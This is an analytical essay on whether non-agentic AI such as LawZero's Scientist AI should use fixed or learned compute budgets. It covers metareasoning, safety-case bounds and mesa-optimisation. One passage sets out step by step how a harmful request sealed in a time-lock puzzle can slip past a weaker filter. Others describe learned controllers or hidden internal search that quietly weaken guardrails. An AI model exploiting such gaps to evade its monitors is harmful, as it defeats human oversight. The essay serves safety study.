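# Fixed inference budgets and learned compute allocation in non-agentic AI

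## Who decides how long a system computes

Inference is running a trained AI system to get an answer, and an inference budget is the amount of computation the system may use on one query. Engineers measure the budget in layers, loops, samples, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or time. The designers can fix the amount in advance or write a rule that stops the computation when some condition holds. Whoever runs the system can also set a limit. In learned allocation, the designers train part of the system to set the amount for each query.

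Designers of any AI system must choose whether the system itself decides how long to compute. This choice raises an additional question for non-agentic AI, meaning systems that their designers intend to answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. A system that chooses to compute for longer is making a decision, and a designer who wants it to make no decisions about the world may or may not want it to make this one.

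### Where the computation goes

A language model is a neural network, a stack of layers that each transform the numbers coming out of the layer before. One run of an input through all the layers is a forward pass. In an ordinary network every input meets the same number of layers, whether it is a child's sum or an open problem in chemistry. (Looped networks, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, are an exception.)

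Designers can also add computation through sampling, which means running the network several times on the same question, with some randomness, and combining the results by a vote or an average. Or they can have a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The model produces one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, so the extra text gives it many more passes, and each pass can build on the text so far.

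The total computation is the product of the number of layers, the tokens per answer and the number of answers. A model with 60 layers that writes 500 tokens per answer and gives 8 answers runs 60 × 500 × 8 = 240,000 layer computations on one question, compared with 60 for a single pass. The length of written reasoning alone varies widely between models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven leading models the same 1,590 probability questions, and their average reasoning length ranged from 400 tokens per answer for GPT-6.1 Sol to 16,900 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

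### Base level and metalevel

Base-level computation works on the question itself. Metalevel control is any process that decides which base-level computation to run next, or when to stop. The distinction comes from work on "rational metareasoning" that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald began in the late 1980s. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes metareasoning as solving the problem of how to solve a problem. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) adds a ground level, where the system finally acts. A system that only outputs a probability does almost nothing at the ground level, so any choices it makes are about its own computation.

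*Learning to select computations* (2017) treats the choice of how long to compute as a formal decision problem. The states are the system's current beliefs, and the actions are computations. Each computation changes the beliefs and carries a penalty, but has no effect outside the system. The best policy keeps computing until no further computation has an expected benefit greater than its penalty. Decision theorists call the expected benefit minus the penalty the value of computation.

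The definition allows metalevel control to happen before the system runs, and there is a good reason to do some of it then. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that selecting the right computations can itself require an enormous amount of computation, and Russell and Wefald had a method for working out parts of the selection beforehand. A designer who settles on eight samples per query has done the crudest version of this, making one metalevel decision for all queries from some knowledge of typical ones, before seeing the query that will arrive.

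### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | Does the amount depend on the input? | What the deciding part was trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth: every input passes through the same number of layers or loops | The network's designer | Before training | No | Nothing; the layers learn to work within the number |
| Fixed sample count: every query gets the same number of sampled answers or explanations | Whoever writes the code that calls the network | Before deployment | No | Nothing |
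| Hand-coded stopping rule, such as "stop when confidence passes 0.95" | The rule's author, through the rule | The author writes it before deployment; it takes effect during each query | It can | The rule: nothing. The signal it reads: whatever the network was trained on |
| Operator-set budget: a limit or effort level | Whoever runs the system | Before a query or a batch of queries | Only if the operator looks at the query first; actual use below the limit can vary | The setting: nothing. The model's use of it: the model's own training |
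| Learned allocation | A trained component | During each query | Yes | An objective that weighs better answers against the cost of computing them |

Adaptive computation and learned allocation, which the table separates, are often confused. Computation is adaptive whenever its amount depends on the input, so a system with a hand-coded stopping rule can be fully adaptive. For example, a system that stops at 0.95 confidence may use one sample on an easy question and forty on a hard one, even though no part of it was trained to allocate computation. A system can therefore give up learned allocation and still be adaptive, and an argument against learned allocation does not necessarily apply to adaptive computation.

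A hand-coded stopping rule relies on a confidence score that the network learns to produce in training. If training leaves the network overconfident on some class of questions, the rule will stop too early on those questions. Retraining the network changes the stopping times even if the rule stays the same. The term "hand-coded" is therefore accurate for the rule but somewhat misleading for the system's behaviour.

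Operator-set budgets have a similar weakness, because the operator chooses an effort label and the model's training determines how many tokens that label produces on a given question. Potash ran four of the seven models at medium effort. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro ran at high because they have no medium setting, and Grok 4.7 ran at low because the projected bill for medium was about $94. Grok still averaged 7,200 reasoning tokens per answer at low, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 500 at medium. The operator does have control through the setting, since Potash checked that changing it changes the token count for each provider. A hard token limit instead cuts the answer off. When that happened in the experiment, Potash raised the limit and asked again.

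### A non-agentic design: the Scientist AI

A prominent design for a non-agentic system is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit whose research team is led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the design addresses the danger that systems trained to imitate people and to optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this implicit agency and contrasts it with explicit agency, where engineers wrap a model in a visible loop that keeps it acting until the task is done. By that standard, a hand-coded sampling loop is explicit because anyone can read its stopping condition.

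What LawZero means by agency matters for the rest of the argument. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, rest it on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained purely to give the right labels high probability has none. Put double weight on one of the labels and it has a little.
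- Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and reasoning.

The design pursues intelligence and limits the other two pillars. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had argued that removing one pillar would be enough, and restricted two for redundancy. A system's control over its own computation can involve all three. More computation increases intelligence, and the choice to use more is a very small affordance. Training that choice to reduce computation introduces a preference, although it is about computations rather than the outside world.

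The system has three parts. The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the statement's posterior probability, which Bayes' rule derives from a prior and the observed data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. The Explainer is a second trained model that proposes latent statements, which are claims relevant to the query whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, so a misleading proposal is still checked against a neutral estimate. The scaffold is ordinary code that calls both models and determines what to release.

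Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the paper that sets out the formal safety case, describe two routes to an answer. The Predictor can respond directly, or the system can average the Predictor's answers over latent statements that the Explainer has sampled. Following one query through the design turns up several places where somebody must choose an amount of computation:

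- The depth of the Predictor's network sets the price of every call to it.
- Something must select the direct route or the averaged one. The paper writes *Q*(*y* | *x*) for the result of either, so its notation does not distinguish a cheap answer from an expensive one.
- On the averaged route, something must set how many sets of latent statements to sample.
- Each set has a size and a structure. The definition of the Explainer speaks of "a small set" of statements, possibly arranged in a chain or a graph, and attaches no number.
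- Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks for two more estimates: the probability of a designated harm if the answer goes out, and the same probability if it does not. Each is a fresh query with the same options.
- Some answers change what they predict, as when a published price forecast moves the market. The scaffold then looks for a value that would still be right once released. There may be several such values or none, and the search has to end somewhere.

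The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it cannot use time saved on an easy question for a hard one unless the scaffold tracks that time.

Calling an AI non-agentic does not settle who should decide how long it computes. Bengio and colleagues require every selection step in the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria, which points to hand-coded rules for anything the scaffold controls. Their harm check already uses such a rule, withholding an answer when the learned prediction of the rise in the log-odds of harm reaches a threshold that people have set. The Explainer, however, would involve learned allocation, because its training would trade length against uncertainty. The 2025 proposal suggests a "variable-time component" for reasoning and a training objective that favours short explanations that effectively reduce the uncertainty of the answer.

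### One query, two routes

Suppose a chemist asks whether a new compound is toxic to the liver at a certain dose (all numbers for this compound are invented). On the direct route, the Predictor makes one forward pass and returns 0.20.

On the averaged route the Explainer proposes a latent statement, that liver enzymes turn the compound into a reactive by-product. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4. It puts the chance of toxicity at 0.7 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false. The law of total probability then gives

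$$P(\text{toxic}) = 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

With one latent statement the sum is trivial. With thirty there are over a billion combinations of true and false, so the system samples. In each of *K* rounds it takes a set of statements from the Explainer, draws truth values *z* for them from the Predictor's probabilities, and asks the Predictor for the chance of toxicity given those values. The answer is the average,

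$$\hat{P}_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(\text{toxic} \mid x, z_k).$$

For this compound, each round returns either 0.7 or 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of *K*, to about 0.15 after 4 rounds and 0.07 after 16. For a second compound, the by-product hardly matters and each round returns 0.32 or 0.28, so one round is enough. A fixed *K* of 16 wastes fifteen rounds on the second compound and still leaves an error of about seven percentage points for the first.

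A hand-coded rule such as "sample until the standard error is below 0.05" handles both compounds. It would run for about 35 rounds on the first and stop almost at once on the second. But if the Explainer never proposes the by-product, every round returns nearly the same number, so the spread is small and the rule stops early on a confident wrong answer.

The averaged answer is also not guaranteed to be better than the direct one. The only optimum of the Predictor's training objective is the exact posterior, where the two routes agree and *K* hardly matters except for sampling noise. The budget matters because real networks fall short of that optimum. Potash measured the gap between the two routes in models with no Scientist AI training, asking in separate calls for the direct probability, the probability of each latent state, and the answer given each state. The average gap was 0.08 in log-odds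 (1.5 percentage points) for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For comparison, the invented compound's gap, 0.20 against 0.34, is 0.72 in log-odds. Where the gaps were large, the latent route was nearer the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

More samples would fix only some of this. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording of the question changed, so averaging would shrink them, but Gemini's stayed the same under rewording, so asking again would not help. The gap can still serve as a warning of error, because larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash notes that part of this is arithmetic, since two answers far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A rule could take both routes with little compute and use more only where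 they disagree.

Suppose the designers nevertheless set *K* to 8 for every compound. One question is how much accuracy this loses on the hard compounds, and how much computation it wastes on the easy ones, compared with a hand-coded rule and with a trained one. The other is whether a fixed *K* removes metalevel control at all. It determines when the Explainer stops but not which computations it runs, so the Explainer can still fill its eight sets with eight different mechanisms or with eight versions of the same one. Training may also have shaped how the Predictor's fixed stack of layers divides its work between easy and hard inputs. A fixed budget might take control over computation away from the system, or it might only move that control to where it is harder to see.

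## The safety case for a fixed budget and the case against it

The main safety argument for a fixed budget is that it removes the choice of how much compute to use. A trained controller decides whether to draw a ninth sample by comparing the expected improvement in the answer with a penalty for the extra compute, and takes the option that scores better. It has options, a ranking of them and a policy tuned by training, which are the same ingredients decision theorists use to describe agents. In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues grant that agency involves more than maximising expected utility, but hold that it is "fundamentally about choice". If the designers set the number of samples at eight, there is no such choice to train, and an auditor can check the arrangement by reading one number.

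A related argument for a fixed budget is that a controller trained to set computing time would bring back some of the freedom that the design removes from the Predictor's answers. Given the prior and the data, every query has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained Predictor has no alternative answer with which to influence anyone. But the prior and the data don't determine when to stop computing, because that also depends on how much one more sample must improve accuracy to justify the extra computing time.

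The natural reply is that a preference about computations is not a preference about the world, and only preferences about the world count as goal-directedness in the 2025 proposal. Taking a ninth sample changes nothing in the world except for using a little electricity and adding a short delay. Under that proposal, pursuing a goal also requires persistent state, which a controller that starts afresh on every query lacks. This reply seems right for a controller trained with a fixed penalty per sample. It is much weaker for one trained on customers' waiting times or the monthly bill, because those are outcomes in the world. The controller could learn to affect them in unwanted ways, for instance by stopping at answers that discourage follow-up questions.

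*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes agentic systems from ordinary processes by their control over resources rather than by their goals. An operating system allots memory and processor time to an ordinary process and terminates it if it exceeds them, whereas agentic systems "invert this relationship". By that standard, learned allocation is a step towards agency even if its objective is harmless and an external cap limits the total. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a controlling model has a fixed total of calls for each problem, so the operator knows the largest possible bill, but the model alone decides how to allocate those calls to worker models. The surrounding software reports the balance after every tenth of the allowance and tells the controller to finish when the budget is nearly gone.

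Both arguments are against training the part of the system that decides how much compute to use. So they also support a hand-coded stopping rule, which leaves no choice to train and is nearly as easy to read as a fixed budget.

### What the Scientist AI safety case commits to

The 2026 safety case from Bengio and colleagues contains several commitments that bear on computing time:

- The Predictor is stateless, partly as a safeguard against strategies that would need memory across many queries.
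- Training never rewards the consequences of deployed answers. Neither the training loss, *J*, nor the update rule, nor the choice among saved versions of the network may depend on what an answer does, or what anyone expects it to do, once it is out.
- The Explainer is "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".
- The audited criteria for selection steps outside the Predictor may include the loss on fixed data, calibration scores, static test suites and the Predictor's own harm estimates.
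- A learned component may choose tool calls, such as database lookups or simulations, if it counts success as improving *J* and not as achieving some effect in the world.

The condition on tool calls comes closest to covering learned allocation, and it is permissive. Drawing an extra sample is a milder step than a database lookup because it doesn't interact with anything outside the system, so a learned controller for samples should be acceptable on the same condition.

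Taken literally, though, the condition includes no penalty for computation. A component trained only to improve *J* would keep making calls as long as each one helped at all, so the designers must add a penalty or a limit. They cannot add the penalty to *J* itself. Suppose the correct answer to a query has a loss of zero and takes ten samples, while a slightly wrong answer has a loss of 0.05 and takes one. With a penalty of 0.01 per sample, the correct answer's total loss is 0.10 and the wrong one's is 0.06, so training would favour the wrong answer. The posterior would no longer be the optimum, which breaks a central requirement of the safety case. The designers would instead have to use the penalty to train a separate component that does not affect the Predictor's probabilities.

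Bengio and colleagues don't say who or what sets the number of samples, and they give no stopping rule. The audit requirement may not cover this decision, because it applies to selection steps outside the Predictor, and the paper's notation counts the averaged answer as part of the Predictor's output. On a strict reading, a sample count learned in training would need no audit. This exemption is probably an unintended result of the notation, because Bengio and colleagues want any agency to be in explicit code that people can inspect.

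A later article, Lu and Bengio (2026) in *AI Safety*, is more explicit about when to do more work. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt a service or open a new weakness. Explicit criteria then determine whether to let the agent proceed, require further verification or human approval, or switch to a safer fallback. Further verification usually takes more computation, so this is a hand-coded rule that allocates more computation to doubtful cases. The design is moving towards adaptive computation under written rules rather than the same amount for every query.

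### Would a trained controller weaken the bound?

The safety case ends in an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a designated harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands of nearly equal loss. They write $R_{\text{shell}}$ for the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ for the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

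$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band and that training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times as common. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a billion. Assuming $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Nobody can compute either factor directly, so the safety case depends on arguments that both are small.

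The theorem treats a Predictor as a function from queries to probabilities. A controller hidden inside that function does not affect the proof, but it could make either factor larger. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small is that the harms in question require many errors that all point the same way. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement has a 1 in 100 chance and they are all independent, the chance of the full pattern is $10^{-20000}$. The theorem does not assume independence, but the example helps show how a controller could matter. Suppose the controller sets computation once per user, and stopping early makes all 100 judgements for that user wrong. The pattern then needs 100 independent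 failures instead of 10,000, and its chance rises to $10^{-200}$. If one learned tendency, such as stopping early on anything phrased as a harm query, makes every judgement wrong at once, the chance is 1 in 100.

Every answer depends on the controller, a single small component, so correlated errors can arise there unusually easily. They can also arise without a controller. An ordinary network can learn a feature that degrades many answers together, and a fixed budget that is too small can degrade the answer to every hard harm query.

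The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on nothing in the training signal favouring dangerous Predictors. A penalty on computation might favour them by accident, because it rewards stopping early and forecasting harm is presumably among the harder tasks. Stopping early on that task can also cause the guardrail to release a harmful answer. The guardrail responds only to how much releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm. A hasty estimate that misses this effect will give about the same probability of harm with and without release, so the difference will be close to zero and the guardrail will allow the answer, even if both probabilities are high. Designers could reduce this danger by exempting the two guardrail queries from the penalty and giving them a generous fixed minimum of computation, whatever they do for other queries.

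The bound concerns Predictors whose errors add up to something like a goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, yet mistakes from too little computation are the main drawback of a fixed budget. The bound can help assess whether a trained controller adds a risk of hidden goals, but it cannot show that this risk is larger than the risk from a Predictor that stops too soon because its budget is fixed.

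### The prediction that adaptive systems win

The best-known argument against a fixed budget comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It argues that "agent AIs", which act for themselves, will be better than "tool AIs", which only inform people, even at informing. The essay counts choosing how much to compute as one of the actions a neural network can take within a single computation, along with choosing which parts of the input to use and consulting an external memory. It predicts that image classifiers with adaptive computation will be faster at a given accuracy than classifiers with a fixed number of iterations, because most inputs lie far from any decision boundary and need little computation.

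The essay also gives what Branwen calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can match the tool by declining to act, and do better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough training data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of learning this to outweigh the losses along the way. Evidence from statistics supports the general idea. When researchers check a clinical trial's results as they arrive, they can often end it after a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial would need. Experiments that give more observations to the quantities that prove hard to estimate can gain 50 percent or more over an even split, which is ideal only when every quantity matters equally and varies equally.

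These are good arguments for adaptive computation but much weaker ones for learned allocation. A sequential trial usually stops on a rule that statisticians wrote into the protocol beforehand. Branwen also cites networks that a numerical equation solver runs repeatedly until the output reaches a hand-set accuracy, so this too is adaptive computation without a trained controller. The superset argument does apply to learned allocation, since a flexible enough controller can imitate any hand-coded rule and can sometimes improve on it. But it doesn't establish how much training the controller needs or how large the improvement is in practice, which has to be measured in experiments. Branwen concedes that adaptive systems are harder to build, can need far more computation to train and may use data less efficiently, with the advantage appearing in the limit.

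Much of the apparent disagreement with LawZero comes from the word "agent". Branwen is willing to call the equation solver a kind of agent. Under a definition that broad, agency inside a computation is useful and mostly harmless, and Bengio and colleagues have no reason to object to it, because they are concerned with preferences about outcomes in the world. Branwen's claim about efficiency therefore doesn't imply that an AI that is non-agentic in LawZero's sense must be inferior.

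The essay's economic argument is harder to answer with a definition. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, removing that step doubles the speed, and competitors will be tempted to remove it. Similarly, an operator with a fixed budget who pays for sixteen samples on every trivial question will want the system to stop sooner, so a ban on all adaptive computation would probably not last. A hand-coded rule would relieve some, and perhaps most, of this pressure without a trained controller.

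### Search that moves inside the network

Another objection is that removing explicit control might encourage a network to learn its own form of control. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a "mesa-optimiser", a network that searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. The danger is that this internal objective may differ from the one the designers trained on. For a Scientist AI, this would be a form of implicit agency.

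Their toy model measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can apply *P* bits in total, and the system faces *N* kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning habits for each situation, or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a network that does *x* bits of search for itself whenever it runs. Each situation then receives

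$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. For example, let each bit of run-time search cost ten bits of training, so that *f*(*x*) = 10*x*. One more bit of search then takes 10/*N* bits of tuning away from each situation and gives one bit back, so search pays whenever *N* is above ten. A system that must answer arbitrary questions about the world presumably faces a very large *N*.

A fixed budget helps safety by limiting search, because search takes time and a network with few layers can do only so much of it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make learned search less likely, and memory or recurrence to make it more likely. They also conjecture, speculatively, that the shallowest or smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. Unlike the argument about choice, this argument for fixed depth does not depend on who sets the limit. But the limit does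 not remove the incentive to search, since training in the toy model with a large *N* still uses all the available running time for search.

They suggest reducing the incentive by hand-coding the search. Chess and Go programs already do this with Monte Carlo tree search, in which ordinary code explores sequences of moves and the network only evaluates them. The more of the search the code performs, the less of it the network needs to learn. For a Scientist AI, this supports using a generous sampling loop with a hand-coded stopping rule. A small fixed sample count would increase the incentive, because the network would have to settle the hard questions in its own layers, where nobody can read the stopping condition.

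Hubinger and colleagues say only that hard-coded search "might decrease the benefit" of learned search, and the caution is justified because the toy model does not support the idea on its own. If the code contributes a fixed number of bits to every situation, the total rises but the best value of *x* does not change. The suggestion also requires diminishing returns, so that an internal search can gain little once the explicit search has found a good answer. That is plausible for many questions but not all.

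They also caution that although building in the search lets designers train the objective directly, it doesn't determine how that objective behaves on inputs unlike the training data. They call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword" because it makes learned search less likely, but if search arises anyway, a network short of time may pursue a proxy that is faster to compute than the intended objective. This risk applies to a tight fixed budget as much as to a controller penalized for every sample.

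A designer who must reach a given accuracy with little computation per query may have to train a larger network, and Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to be more likely to contain learned search. Comparing a fixed-budget system with an adaptive one of the same size could therefore make the fixed budget look safer than it is. It is fairer to compare systems that perform equally well.

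Some writers doubt that the incentive exists. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training tends not to favour internal search, except in cases such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit as shortcuts. If that is right, the danger is small in most domains, and so is the benefit of the hand-coded remedy. Whether real networks search internally is an empirical question, and the 2019 paper offered theory but no experiments.

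### Filters with less computation than the model they guard

The Scientist AI is meant partly as a guardrail for other systems, and in that role a loss of accuracy is itself a safety problem. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and they mention run-time optimisation as an additional defence. They also call it a crucial safety property that accuracy reliably improves with more computing power. A designer who sets a low fixed budget therefore gives up some of that protection.

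Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a version of this worry. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before a language model does and rejects the harmful ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The steps are roughly these:

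1. Ordinary harmless prompts contain some randomness, because people can phrase the same request in many ways.
2. An attacker seals a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle and uses the puzzle's bits in place of that randomness. The result reads like any other harmless prompt.
3. The language model recovers the bits, spends the time needed to open the puzzle and carries out the request.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open the puzzle, and without opening it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

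The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it concerns a purpose-built language model that, by the paper's own account, may behave in a contrived way. It shows that no fast filter works for every model, but fast filters may still work on the models people use.

The theorem is an argument for giving the filter more computation, but not for letting it vary how long it computes. A filter that spent a long time on suspicious prompts and little on the rest would have to recognise harmless prompts early, and the theorem rules that out. It would have to spend the full time on every prompt of this kind, so neither a trained controller nor a hand-coded rule could save any time. Extra samples in parallel would not help either, because the best-known puzzles rely on repeated squaring, which seems impossible to speed up with parallel work.

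Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some notions of harm, a filter on the model's outputs can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. They explicitly direct both results at the Scientist AI. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the guardrail matches it and uses similar computation.

The reply in the 2026 safety case is to widen the margins and abstain. If the Predictor's error is at most $\delta$, a system that wants the true posterior probability of harm to be below *h* can release an answer only when

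$$Q(\text{harm}) < h - \delta.$$

With *h* at 0.10 and an error of up to 0.06, the system releases an answer only when the estimate is below 0.04. If more computation reduces the error to 0.01, the limit rises to 0.09. A system with a low budget therefore withholds answers with estimates between 0.04 and 0.09 that it would have released with more computation. Because it withholds these answers, a weaker predictor is not necessarily more dangerous, and the extra refusals seem acceptable for many uses.

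The reply depends on knowing $\delta$, however, and Bengio and colleagues leave the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work. Their accuracy argument also concerns typical queries. It allows for rare ones on which the Predictor is overconfident, and an attacker would look for those. For example, an honest filter that cannot open the puzzle in a time-lock prompt reports a low probability of harm, because prompts of that kind are almost always harmless. Its estimate may be perfectly calibrated across all such prompts, so the filter has no signal to abstain. It could block the harmful prompts only by also rejecting harmless ones of the same kind, which would make the model much less useful.

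Abstention can also cause harm. The safety case depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and Bengio and colleagues note that settings where this is false need a separate analysis. For example, if a guardrail withholds a warning about a drug interaction because its budget ran out, that is not necessarily the safer outcome.

One suggestion for future work is an explicit estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates, so that the guardrail's threshold could adapt. The system could also use the estimated error to decide when to stop sampling. It would sample until the error is small enough, and abstain if the error is still too large after a fixed maximum number of samples. This would combine abstention with adaptive computation and keep the decision rule in readable code, although the rule would again depend on a trained estimator.

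### Findings that would favour each side

The strongest evidence for keeping the decision out of training would be that hand-coded rules achieve nearly the same accuracy as trained controllers for the same computation, since a trained controller would then add risk for little benefit. Evidence that trained controllers use less computation on harm queries than on other queries of equal difficulty would also support keeping it out. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether, among Predictors with the same loss, features visible to the training process predict some measurable stand-in for danger. Researchers could run this test with and without a controller.

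Choosing a strictly fixed amount of compute over a readable, hand-coded rule would be justified only if such rules failed systematically, for instance because networks learned to produce the confidence scores that end the computation early.

The case for learned allocation would be stronger if trained controllers clearly beat the best hand-coded rules on the hard and unusual queries a guardrail is meant to catch, or if a fixed budget needed margins so wide that the system refused most useful requests. It would be stronger still if researchers found that networks with fixed budgets run their own search, or divide their layers between easy and hard work, without being designed to. Fixing the budget would then have reduced accuracy without removing the internal control it was supposed to remove.

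## What decision theory says a fixed budget costs

How much a fixed budget loses depends on how well an ideal controller could have done with the same computation. Decision theory defines that ideal and, for simple problems, lets us calculate the loss. Sometimes the loss is almost nothing, but in other cases a fixed budget gives the hardest queries a tenth of the computation they should have.

### The value of one more computation

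Let *b* stand for a system's current beliefs and *U*(*b*) for the reward it can expect if it stops now and gives the best answer those beliefs support. Running a computation *c* changes the beliefs, and the system may then run others before it stops. If it runs *N* computations in all, starting with *c* and choosing the rest as well as possible, the value of *c* is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\Big[U(b_N)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{cost}(c_i)\Big]-U(b),$$

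where $b_N$ stands for the beliefs at the end. *Learning to select computations* takes the definition from Russell and Wefald, whose ideal controller always runs the computation with the highest value. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, simplified the calculation by valuing each step as if it were the last, so that *N* is always 1.

For a system that reports probabilities, the reward is accuracy. In the liver-toxicity example, one round of the averaged route has a standard deviation σ of 0.29 for the first invented compound and 0.02 for the second. After *K* rounds the expected squared sampling error is σ²/*K*, so one more round reduces it by σ²/(*K*(*K* + 1)). If the designers think a round is worth running only when it reduces the squared error by at least 0.0004, the first compound should get 15 rounds and the second only one.

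If the two kinds of compound are equally common and the designers must set a single number, the best choice is 10. Adding the error to the cost of the rounds gives an average loss of 0.0083 per query, compared with 0.0063 when each compound gets its own number. The fixed budget is about a third worse. When rounds are cheap, the ratio of the two losses approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of }\sigma^2}}{\text{mean of }\sigma}.$$

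With two equally common kinds of query, this ratio cannot exceed 1.41. But if one query in a hundred is hard and the rest have almost no spread, the ratio approaches 10, and each hard query gets a tenth of the rounds it should have. Fixed budgets therefore do worst when hard queries are rare, as they presumably are for a guardrail.

These figures make the adaptive system look better than it would be in practice, because they assume it is given each query's spread in advance. A real system has to estimate the spread from the samples it has already taken, and its estimate will be wrong if the Explainer has missed the mechanism that matters.

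### Why an exact controller costs more than it saves

To calculate the exact value of a computation, a controller has to account for every result the computation could have, every further computation it could run after each result, and so on. Godara and Alemán (2024) point out in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* that this problem is always at least as hard as the one the system is trying to solve. In their model of a planner choosing repeatedly among several options, the number of states grows exponentially with both the number of options and the number of choices.

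A controller that did all this for each query would usually spend more time deciding whether to think than it could save by thinking less, while a fixed budget takes no time to look up. A fixed budget can therefore be the rational choice even for a designer with no safety concerns.

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved a bound that could help in choosing the number of computations to allow. On average, the ideal controller runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing the truth would raise the expected reward by 0.2 and each computation costs 0.01, the average cannot exceed 20 computations.

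Individual queries can still run much longer. In one example, the system compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. If each trial takes little enough compute, the system should keep testing the second option while its counts of successes and failures differ by at most one. The counts can stay that close for any number of trials, although the probability of this falls exponentially as the number of trials grows. Any hard cap therefore causes some loss on this problem, but the loss is very small when the cap is generous.

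Practical controllers use approximations. The single-step rule takes little compute, but it tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. *Learning to select computations* gives the example of an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to rule out serious damage, so the single-step rule assigns no value to running it, even if two or three together would be enough. A guardrail whose estimate is far above its threshold would have the same problem.

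Even so, crude approximations can work well. Russell and Wefald admitted that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, yet their Othello program soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the gain came from how the controller, which needed no training, chose which ones to examine.

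*Learning to select computations* also tested a controller trained to estimate the value of each computation as a weighted sum of a few easily calculated quantities. The task was to choose among two to five options after simulating them, with at most 25 steps and a penalty for each simulation. The trained controller scored 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the exact optimum and 0.60 for the single-step rule. A deep reinforcement learning system scored 0.58 after training on more than 200,000 episodes.

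A policy that always simulated up to the limit scored 0.20, but this score is a poor measure of how much a fixed budget hurts performance. The penalty per simulation ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. At the highest penalty, 24 simulations lost 2.4, more than the maximum reward of 1, so any designer who knew the penalty would have chosen fewer. It is more useful to compare the trained controller with the single-step rule, which it outscored by about 9%. On a simpler task, deciding when to stop collecting evidence for a yes/no prediction, the average improvement was 20%.

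### Choosing the program in advance

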